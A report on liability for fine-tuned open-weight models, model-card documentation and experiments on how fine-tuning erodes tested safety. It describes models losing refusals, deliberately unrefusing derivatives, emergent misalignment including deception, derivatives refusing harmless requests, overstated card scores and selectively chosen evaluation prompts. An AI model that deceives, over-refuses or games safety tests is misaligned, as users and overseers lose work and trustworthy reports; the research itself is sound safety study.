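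The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over reviving such rules.

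### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American liability law is mostly state law. A patient suing for negligence has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A product liability claim depends more on the product than on the company's conduct, so a careful company can lose, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. Generally, the supplier of a component is liable for the finished product only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it. That rule would help a developer that has never heard of the firm.

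A firm can offer an audit as evidence of care in a negligence case, but in a product liability case the audit helps mainly if it shows that the tool was not defective.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers the model's developer, the firm that adapts it and the hospital that uses it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the adapting firm can still blame the developer.

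The California Senate Judiciary Committee said in its bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence. It cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The passenger had claimed only against the airline, so the ruling offers little guidance on dividing responsibility for a modified model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) observe in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that verifiable examples of harm caused by modifiers are scarce, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

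### What a licence can shift

Software under permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 comes "as is", without a warranty. This makes it hard for the firm to sue the developer for breach of contract if the model is flawed. The disclaimer does not affect the patient, who never agreed to the licence, and the Directive bars any contract term that limits liability towards an injured person.

Contracts can still decide which company ends up paying. Williams and colleagues note that an indemnity clause could favour either side. The Directive expressly upholds an agreement not to seek a share of the compensation from the maker of a software component if that maker was a small enterprise. It has no equivalent rule for a large developer, whose disclaimer would have to be valid under national law. The contract between the firm and the hospital may matter more in practice, because the two negotiate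 it, whereas nobody negotiates the terms of a model download. They can use it to settle how long the hospital keeps logs and whether an auditor may see the fine-tuning data.

Restrictions on use are harder to make binding. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that standard open-source licences mainly deal with copyright and redistribution and do not restrict particular applications. Suppose the developer releases its model under Apache 2.0 and posts a separate policy that forbids medical use. The firm can argue that the licence already permits any use and that it never agreed to the policy. To avoid this, the developer has to write the restriction into the licence. The model is then no longer open source in the traditional sense, and the developer could lose the Directive's exclusion.

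Even a clear restriction is difficult to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it. A developer cannot see how its models are used on other people's computers. Someone who got the weights from a repackager may never have accepted the developer's terms, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. Even a successful lawsuit would not eliminate the copies already distributed.

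A restriction may also protect the developer less in court than the developer hopes. Under the Directive, a warning cannot make a defective product safe, and courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. Medical fine-tunes of general models are common enough that a developer would struggle to call one unforeseeable.

### Three arguments about who should answer

The rules above are partly unsettled, so the arguments behind them matter. Two versions of the missing allergy example help to compare those arguments. In the first, the base model tends to omit items that appear late in a long record, and the firm's fine-tuning doesn't change this. In the second, the base model reports allergies reliably, but some of the firm's sample summaries omitted them, and the adapted model learned to do the same.

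Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. Developers control training, testing and release. Those who build products control what data the model can reach, what the system logs and whether a person must approve its actions. On this view, the developer bears much of the responsibility for the first failure and the firm for the second.

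The principle is hard to apply because several parties controlled something relevant to each failure. The firm could have tested the base model before choosing it, and the hospital could have had a pharmacist check every summary. Buytaert accepts that responsibility may be shared, but the principle does not determine each party's share. It could also reward a developer for publishing the weights, since doing so gives up control over everything that follows. A natural reply is that publishing was itself a choice, made when the developer could still test the model. That reply works for the first failure, where the flaw existed at release. It is much weaker for the second, where the developer would have had to anticipate the firm's data.

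Under an economic argument associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose the developer would spend €300,000 to find and fix the model's tendency to drop late items, while each firm using the model would spend €20,000 to find it and work around it. If 200 firms build on the model, they would spend €4 million in total, so the developer should do the work. If only one firm uses the model on long records, that firm should do it. With these invented figures, the two costs are equal at 15 firms. The firm is the obvious choice for the second failure because it has the training examples and the developer does not.

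This argument depends on figures that nobody knows, and the developer of a downloadable model does not even know how many firms rely on it. In an ordinary supply chain, if the law makes a firm pay for a flaw that its supplier could fix for less, the firm can contract with the supplier to fix it. Open release removes most of that bargaining. This seems a good reason to give developers a standing duty to test for general flaws before release, and modifiers a duty to test for their own use.

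Both arguments depend on the harm having a main cause. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, described the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to an outcome, it can be difficult to hold any of them responsible. In the hospital's case, the base model might drop a few late items, the fine-tuning might make its summaries shorter, and the hospital might have cut its review time because the tool had worked well. Together these could injure the patient even if each decision was reasonable.

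One answer is to let the patient recover everything from any liable company, so that the patient doesn't have to work out how much each one contributed to the harm. Critics can fairly object that this makes the richest or nearest defendant pay for other people's mistakes. The Directive addresses this by letting that defendant recover a share from the others. But a firm must prove what the developer contributed to recover that share, so the problem of many hands returns as a dispute between companies.

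### Three ways to regulate

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare three policies for downstream developers, their term for the modifiers in this example.

Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for instance by requiring them to register, document their changes and test the result. A regulator could then act against a dangerous fine-tune without waiting for the original developer. But modifiers are numerous and varied, many are small, and they may know too little about the base model to judge the risk. The paper therefore proposes a narrower duty, which would apply only if the original model is regulated and the modifier either knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or has other reason to believe that the change created unacceptable risk.

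This would spare most start-ups, but it could also reward firms for not testing, because a firm that weakens a model by accident and never tests it has no reason to believe anything is wrong. The narrow version might also fail to cover the missing allergy, because a regime for the most powerful models would probably exclude an 8-billion-parameter one. A broader testing duty would suit the second failure well, but it would help with the first only if the firm's tests also revealed inherited flaws.

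The second policy would make developers guard against modification. They could test how fine-tuning changes a model, leave a safety margin, and monitor or restrict what customers do. According to the paper, however, many of these measures are impractical for open models, and developers might respond by forbidding useful changes. That leaves the work a developer can do before release, such as fine-tuning its own model to see what breaks and publishing the limits within which others can safely change it. This work is the most direct remedy for the first failure, but for the second, a developer could at best supply a good test suite and hope that the firm runs it.

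The third policy would rely on tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) and voluntary guidance. Courts can deal with risks that no legislator foresaw, and companies pay only when harm occurs. But claimants know far less than developers, legal doctrine changes slowly, and compensation comes too late for a catastrophe. The Directive partly addresses claimants' lack of knowledge, because its disclosure rules and presumptions help them with both failures, but it does nothing about compensation coming too late for a catastrophe.

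Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance in any case, requiring developers to consider modification wherever governments regulate developers, and placing targeted duties on modifiers later if harms from modified models accumulate. That order makes sense for severe misuse, where the most capable base models matter most, but it is less convincing for clinical tools. If investigators rarely check whether a harmful model had been modified, the evidence needed to justify regulating modifiers will not accumulate.

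### Where the flaw arose

The table applies the law to the two failures, assuming that the omission makes the tool defective.

| Claim | Flaw already in the base model | Flaw introduced by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Patient against the firm, under the EU Directive | Firm liable, because it answers for its components | Firm liable |
| Patient against the developer, under the EU Directive | Developer liable if its model was a commercial product and was itself defective | Developer probably not liable if it proves that the flaw arose later |
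| Firm against the developer, for a share of the compensation | Possible, subject to national law and any valid waiver | Little prospect |
| Patient in California, for negligence | Developer or firm, if it should have found the flaw | Firm, if it was careless with its data or tests |

Only the first row is the same for both failures. In the others, the result depends on evidence about two models, which may be inconclusive. Suppose an auditor runs 500 records containing allergies through both. The base model omits the allergy from 5 summaries and the adapted model from 30. At least 25 of the adapted model's omissions must be on records the base model handled correctly, so the fine-tuning or something else the firm changed is the likely cause of most of them. But the injured patient's record could be one of the other five. The auditor would have to repeat the comparison on that record, several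 times if the output varies, with the exact weights and prompt the hospital used that day. This is impossible if the firm has since replaced the weights without keeping a copy.

The comparison can also mislead. If the firm started from a version released before post-training, that version may summarise any record badly, so an allergy missing from its summary would not show that the base model was defective. Prompts and settings can also change the result, and the firm has a reason to pick ones on which the base model does badly, while the developer has the opposite incentive.

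## Surveys of what documentation reaches those who adapt a model

To trace the missing allergy to the base model or the fine-tuning, an auditor has to know which base model the firm started from, what the firm trained it on, and which tests each party ran. For a published model, the auditor would usually look in the model card, a page of documentation written by the uploader. Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the format in 2019. Hugging Face later adopted it as a text file with a machine-readable header that includes fields for the licence, base model and training datasets.

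### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, surveyed the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 425 (85%) an explicit licence, 376 (75.2%) safety-specific fields and 106 (21.2%) an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids. Such policies may not bind anyone, as the discussion of licences explains. The survey left out the policy for Alibaba's Qwen models because neither their cards nor their licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including their policy would have raised the share of models with one to about 40%. Leaving it out makes sense if the aim is to measure what a modifier would see.

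Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords in 12 risk categories taken from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. Information security matched the most cards (288), followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256). But some of the keywords are ordinary words. "Capabilities" counts towards both of those categories, "availability" towards information security and "environment" towards environmental impact. A card with the sentence "This model has strong coding capabilities and runs in any Python environment" would match three risk categories but contain no safety information. A card reporting that the model left the allergy out of 12 of 500 test summaries would not match any keywords. The 75.2% figure appears to rest on the same search, so it probably overstates how many cards have useful safety information.

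The survey also found that a model's popularity barely predicted how much its card covered, with downloads accounting for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards contained many of the keywords, while Qwen's contained few. However, all 500 models are popular, which limits the comparison. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites earlier work that scored cards from 0 to 5 and found higher scores among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the 1,000 least-downloaded. Popularity may therefore help distinguish well-documented models from poorly documented ones across the whole platform, but it is little help to a firm choosing between two well-known base models.

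Grading the content of each card is slower but more informative. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) classified each topic in 100 cards as detailed, mentioned or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, which makes the cards hard to compare automatically.

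Even a detailed model card can be wrong. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the scores on model cards with the models' measured performance and found that 88% of model authors had overstated their scores. The comparison covered only models with a reported macro F1 score, a measure used for classifiers, so the rate may not apply to models that write summaries.

### A census of adapted models

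In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used a January 2026 snapshot to collect the 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters tagged as descending from four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, released by Meta, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba. A keyword filter removed model cards without terms related to fine-tuning or safety, leaving 1,298. They then used a language model to judge, yes or no, whether each remaining card explicitly documented each of four things: the fine-tuning task, the method, the training dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures.

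Han and Takahashi repeated the process for Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to the base model in the hospital's case. The table gives the share of cards that passed each question.

| Documented on the card | Small models: number | Share of the 1,298 filtered cards | Share of all 2,688 derivatives | Llama 3.1 8B: share of all 3,353 derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1,067 | 82% | 40% | 56% |
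| Method | 1,060 | 82% | 39% | 62% |
| Training dataset | 362 | 28% | 13% | 24% |
| Safety | 147 | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| All four | 65 | 5% | 2% | 6% |

The shares of all derivatives are probably closer to the truth than the shares of cards that passed the filter. Some of the removed cards may have documented the model in terms the filter did not include, but a fine-tuned model's card with no recognisable term for fine-tuning or safety is unlikely to help an auditor much.

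The answers are also rough. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model, which will have misread some cards, and a "yes" on safety can be a reason for concern. Among the models they picked for testing, Han and Takahashi recorded a safety note for several whose cards announced that the uploader had removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They call safety notes "a poor prior" for deciding which models need attention. Their tests of the models' behaviour are covered with the other experiments in the next section.

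The firm's sample summaries may be the reason the allergy is missing, so the gap in dataset documentation matters most in that case. Only about a quarter of the Llama 3.1 8B derivatives had a model card that documented the dataset at all.

Test results are more common, but they cover a single training run. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined 296 cards from the 5,000 most-downloaded fine-tuned language models. Most (73%) gave evaluation results for the released version, but none reported how often the same training recipe fails. Fine-tuning involves some randomness, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Two cards disclosed that the released model was the best of three runs. If the firm did the same and then retrained every quarter, its published score would tend to overstate how well the next version performs.

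### Family trees with missing branches

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. One family, which began with an IBM model, had 147 members over five generations. On average, a derivative's model card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

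A shorter card can be just as good, since a derivative's card can link to its parent's instead of repeating it. Software that generates a card automatically may record training settings more reliably than a person would, but it has no information about how many hospitals the clinical notes came from or whether anyone checked the sample summaries for omissions.

These family trees include only the relationships that uploaders declare. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the platform in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% had tags identifying the model's family. Even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Some untagged models are original and have no parent to name. Uploaders also often copy tags from other repositories, so some tags are wrong.

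Software can predict some of the missing documentation. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found more than half of the fields for licence and method of adaptation empty. They trained classifiers to predict missing entries from each model's configuration file and existing tags, with 91.3% accuracy for the model's task. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) instead left missing fields blank. (An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and licences that went into a product.) Predictions are useful for suggesting an entry to an uploader or finding models to investigate, but an auditor should keep them separate from declarations, because a predicted licence does not give a firm permission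 to do anything.

### Licence terms that disappear

Licences are easier to track than safety claims because most fall into a few standard types. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models in 320,065 pairs and found that they differed in 14.98%, or about 48,000. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement and its restrictions, yet the most common replacements were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such restrictions.

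More terms disappear when developers build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 362,424 links between models and applications on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and counted a licence conflict in 35.5%. That rate depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. It was 3.2% under a compatibility table from the EU's licensing tool, which was designed for conventional software. Most of the difference comes from licences written for AI models, which often restrict how people may use the models.

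The same group extended the chain back to the training data in *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). In 62.3% of 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, at least one link had no declared licence. Where every link had one, permissive licences were kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but AI-specific licences were kept from model to application only 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has an AI-specific licence. Of the 321 applications that used the model and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's.

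These figures do not measure the rate of illegal use. The licence label on an application normally covers its own code, and an application that only directs users' computers to download the model may not be redistributing it. The sample is also unusual because the chains include only models that declare their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. The findings are stronger evidence about whether licence terms reach the people who use a model. For instance, some AI-specific licences forbid medical decision-making, and a hospital that read only the application's licence would not learn of the restriction.

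Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of the permissively labelled models they checked lacked the full licence text, which those licences require people to pass on. Restrictions can also go missing when a model is adapted. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Central Kurdish speech models that someone fine-tuned from weights with a non-commercial restriction, using audiobooks whose terms did not allow adaptation. The cards for the new models and their dataset mentioned neither restriction.

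### The hospital's documents

The table shows what the software firm in the running example can do with the claims in the developer's model card, assuming the card is better than most.

| Claim on the developer's card | Can the firm check it? | After the firm's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The model has 8 billion parameters | Yes, from the downloaded files | Still true, unless the firm prunes or distils the model |
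| It scores 80% on a public summarisation test | Yes, by repeating the test | Obsolete for the adapted model |
| It refuses 95% of harmful requests | Only if the developer published the requests and scoring method | Obsolete for the adapted model |
| The developer removed patient records from the training data | No, the firm can only repeat it | Unchanged for the base model, but irrelevant to the firm's own notes |
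| Outside experts tested the model before release | Only if there is a public report or the experts confirm it | Applies only to the base model |
| The licence allows commercial use | Partly, since the firm can read the licence but not trace the rights in the data | Still applies to the base model |

The claims that matter most for patient safety are in the second and third rows. The firm can test both, but adapting the model makes them out of date. If the firm copies the developer's refusal rate into its sales material, the figure may be accurate for the base model but misleading about the product. The firm should measure the rate again and publish both figures with their dates. It should also save the original card with the weights it downloaded, because an auditor who later compares the two models will need the developer's claims as they stood at the time.

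The hospital depends even more on what others tell it, since it has seen at most the clinical notes it supplied. If the firm documented its work as most uploaders in the census did, the hospital would learn at best that the model summarises clinical notes and that the firm used LoRA, but not whether the sample summaries included allergies.

### Proposals for fuller records

Chae and colleagues propose that a longer document, the safety card, accompany the model. It would state the exact base model and any merging. It would also list influences that do not appear in a record of copied weights, such as training on another model's answers or using another model to grade responses. For example, the firm could have used a commercial chatbot to write its sample summaries. An omission learned from the chatbot would then have come from a company that appears nowhere in the model's lineage.

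The template also has fields for observed behaviour under stated test conditions, known failures and untested topics. It includes a notice that the safety results apply only to that release, and anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card. For the hospital, this is much better than a warning that a model "may generate harmful content". But the template's medical checks test whether the model avoids diagnosis and refers people to professionals. The firm's tool could pass all of them and still omit allergies, so the firm would have to add a test for its own task.

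One objection is the work involved, since the template runs to several pages and small modifiers may fill it in carelessly. Chae and colleagues accept that too much disclosure can crowd out useful information, but argue that the readers are mostly technical and can handle more detail than ordinary consumers. Language models could do some of the drafting. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), 54.17% of the generated cards were fully correct, and the rest typically had one faulty section. Many errors arose from contradictions between files in the repository, which automatic drafting can't fix.

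A more serious objection is that the developer still writes the card and has reasons to make the model look good. Chae and colleagues reply that selective disclosure would be harder if the card, the use policy and the licence had to agree. That would expose some contradictions, but one company writes all three, and they can agree and still be wrong. Chae and colleagues also suggest third-party audits and checks by the platform, which address the problem more directly. Signed records can also help establish who made a statement and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it is true.

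### What a repository cannot show

The software firm in the example would not appear in any of these surveys, because it never uploads its model. Private adaptations may be better documented than public ones, because a hospital can demand records in the contract and medical device law requires a technical file. They may also be documented less well, because no outsider can point out an empty field. Surveys of public repositories cannot show which is the case.

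Counting every repository equally also distorts the picture of use. Longpre and colleagues kept only the 851,000 of 1.88 million models that had at least 200 downloads, and these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Missing model cards on the other million therefore matter little to most users. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use too, since a hospital can run one downloaded copy for years, while automated software may fetch a model repeatedly without using it.

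None of the surveys measured harm. A model may work well despite an empty card, or injure a patient despite a thorough one. Careful developers may both write better cards and build safer models, in which case requiring careless developers to write longer cards would improve their cards more than their models. To find out whether documentation prevents harm, researchers would have to connect what a hospital knew when it chose a model with what later happened to its patients.

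## Experiments on what adaptation does to a model's tested safety

The 95% refusal rate on the developer's model card applies only to the base model. Researchers measure how much fine-tuning changes such results by giving a model the same requests before and after.

Much of the later work responds to an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. They then fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers, for one epoch (a single pass through the data). Training on Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate of Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%, and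 that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect on both.

A company could therefore weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Adding refusals to the training data only partly prevented this. When Qi and colleagues added 250 harmful requests, each paired with a suitable refusal, to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell to 21.8%, still about four times the original. Adding 1,000 such examples did no better. Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, and smaller batches, which make the steps more erratic, generally weakened refusals further.

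### How much the result varies between runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined whether repeating such an experiment would give the same result. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same two collections. They ran each combination five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Including the versions saved after each epoch, they tested 150 models on 440 unsafe requests.

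Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly made both models comply with substantially more requests, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, after four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased average compliance for Llama and had no clear effect on Mistral. One fine-tuned model refused a request for abuse aimed at Asian students on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

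A good score for one of the firm's quarterly versions is therefore weak evidence about the next. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and found that it became less harmful, which they attribute to the service's safeguards. A firm that fine-tunes downloaded weights on its own computers does not have those safeguards.

### Measuring skill alongside safety

Most of these studies picked the training settings more or less arbitrarily, whereas a firm keeps training until the model does its job well. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that safety experiments should do the same. They trained each of four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets, using four LoRA settings, for five epochs. One dataset was Alpaca. On the other four, the researchers could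 check whether the models' answers were right: school maths problems, science questions answered with reasoning, multiple-choice science questions answered with one letter, and true-or-false questions about a passage.

They tested every version on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four existing collections. Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to detect unsafe content, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers it flagged, before fine-tuning and for the most accurate version on each task.

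| Model | Before | School maths | Science with reasoning | One-letter science | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter models ended close to where they started, apart from the two very high figures in the one-letter column, which are probably errors. Differences of one or two points are too small to interpret, because Fraser and colleagues' results varied so much with the seed alone. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model began with an unusually high rate, and fine-tuning on three of the four tasks made it much safer.

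Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. A study that stopped after one epoch would have tested many of these models near their most harmful. A firm would more likely ship the last version, because it is usually the most accurate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say it is unclear why harmfulness fell.

This seems to contradict Fraser and colleagues, who found that compliance rose or stayed high as training went on, but at least part of the disagreement may come from the two groups' different measures. A model can comply with a request and still give a harmless answer, for example by explaining why the plan is dangerous. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on both measures after training on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and last epochs while compliance rose.

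### When the judge is wrong

The 48.7% and 35.8% figures come from models that had learned to answer science questions with a single letter. Some of these models then answered the safety prompts in the same way. If someone asks how to commit a crime and the model replies "C", the answer is useless and also harmless. Llama Guard nonetheless marked many such replies as unsafe, probably because they looked nothing like the conversations it had learned from. (It is itself a fine-tune of a Llama model, and a later section discusses judges that share a family with the model under test.)

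Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model, in their case the older GPT-2, so a high value can be a sign that the answers are incoherent. An auditor could more simply read fifty of the answers, which would expose this failure within minutes.

The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on school maths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored as much less harmful than the original on one of the four prompt collections and more harmful on another. A firm that wanted a favourable comparison could use the first collection and report only that result without saying anything false. An auditor should therefore fix the prompts, the judge and the settings before seeing any results.

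Methods intended to protect a model during fine-tuning need the same scrutiny. SafeLoRA compares each LoRA correction with the change that post-training made to the original model, and adjusts corrections whose direction differs too much from that change. On school maths, it cut the larger Llama model's harmfulness from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On science with reasoning, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the larger Qwen model was less accurate than the ordinary fine-tune, and its harmfulness was 9.7%, compared with 5.7%.

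### Models that people have published

Laboratory fine-tunes may not resemble the models that organisations download. Han and Takahashi, whose census of model cards appears in the previous section, also tested published derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They used 15 public benchmarks and grouped the results into four scores out of 100. The table shows the average change from the original model after post-training.

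| Score | Eight Llama derivatives | Four Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 4.9 points worse | 0.7 points better |
| Resisting requests for help with cyberattacks | 4.8 points worse | 2.3 points worse |
| Accepting harmless requests | 2.6 points better | 20.1 points worse |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 points worse | 9.2 points worse |

The Llama averages overstate how much safety was lost through fine-tuning. One of the eight models is the base version, which Meta released without post-training, so it had no safety training to lose. Excluding that model, the average loss on harmful requests is 3.1 points, and the loss on cyberattacks shrinks to 0.6.

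Behind the averages, individual models also differed widely, and a fine-tune's stated purpose is evidently a poor guide to its effect on safety. Vikhr-Instruct, a Llama derivative, was 6.2 points better than the original model at resisting harmful requests. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative for programming, was 13.5 points worse than its original, while a Llama derivative whose uploader had deliberately weakened its refusals was only 1.9 points worse.

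All four Qwen derivatives refused more harmless requests than the original did. One scored 18.5 points higher on harmful requests and 29.7 lower on harmless ones, so it had mostly become more reluctant to answer anything sensitive. A hospital could find this more disruptive than weaker refusals, because a summary tool that won't write about an overdose can't produce letters for the patients who most need them.

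Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models covering a variety of tasks and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Their results show how widely published derivatives can differ, but a random sample of derivatives from Hugging Face might have quite different averages.

### Emergent misalignment

The experiments described so far concern a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that some models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear when the training code was secure or when the prompts presented the flawed code as teaching material.

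How often misaligned answers occur depends heavily on the questions. The original study's best-known result, a rate of about 20%, came from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the study's rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed 240 neutral sentences. Any general harm from fine-tuning affects both copies, so the difference between them isolates what the insecure code caused. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it under both random seeds. In five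 of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task.

Training on reckless medical advice gave much worse results. All 12 models became misaligned, so early that no stopping point avoided misalignment while preserving 90% of task performance. This was partly because some test questions concerned safety and harm, which is close to what the advice had taught. Scores on a separate truthfulness test, which was further from the training material, fell in seven of the 12 models.

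Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to separate such cases. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and invented facts, leaving out test items from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

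so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. A rise from 10% to 28%, for example, gives 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.236. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained on the same prompts with good answers, and those models barely changed.

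Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more vulnerable, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability, though their largest model had only 70 billion parameters. The training data explains some of the disagreement. Training on insecure code had little effect on the smaller models in either study, at least on the standard questions, while training on bad advice affected models of all sizes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice also raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

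Some of the measured effect may not be misalignment, because all eight models in Domingues and colleagues' study gave fewer coherent answers after training, and Ministral-3-14B, the most affected, also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability. LoRA may have reached too little of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which could explain that model's near-zero result. Each combination had only one training run. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied and sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

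The controls are reassuring for the software firm, since accurate clinical notes are much more like the good answers than the bad ones. The experiments are less informative about careless data, because they used datasets of deliberately bad answers, while a firm whose sample summaries sometimes omit an allergy has a small proportion of accidentally bad examples.

### Why training on one thing changes another

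One explanation is forgetting. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to suit the new examples, and nothing in the process preserves earlier behaviour that the new examples don't exercise. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested remedies that researchers had developed for forgetting in general. The most successful kept a store of harmful requests, together with the scores z that the original model gave to each possible next token. While the model trained on its new task, it minimised

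task loss + λ × ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the changing model's scores for a stored request x, and λ sets how heavily a departure from the original counts. Across three model families and three tasks, the methods reduced successful attacks compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the forgetting account but doesn't prove it, because rehearsing refusals would probably help whatever the cause.

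In a more direct test, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, replaced the answers with ones from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained that model on them. Safety fell far less than with the original answers, though the procedure was otherwise the same. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from new content rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

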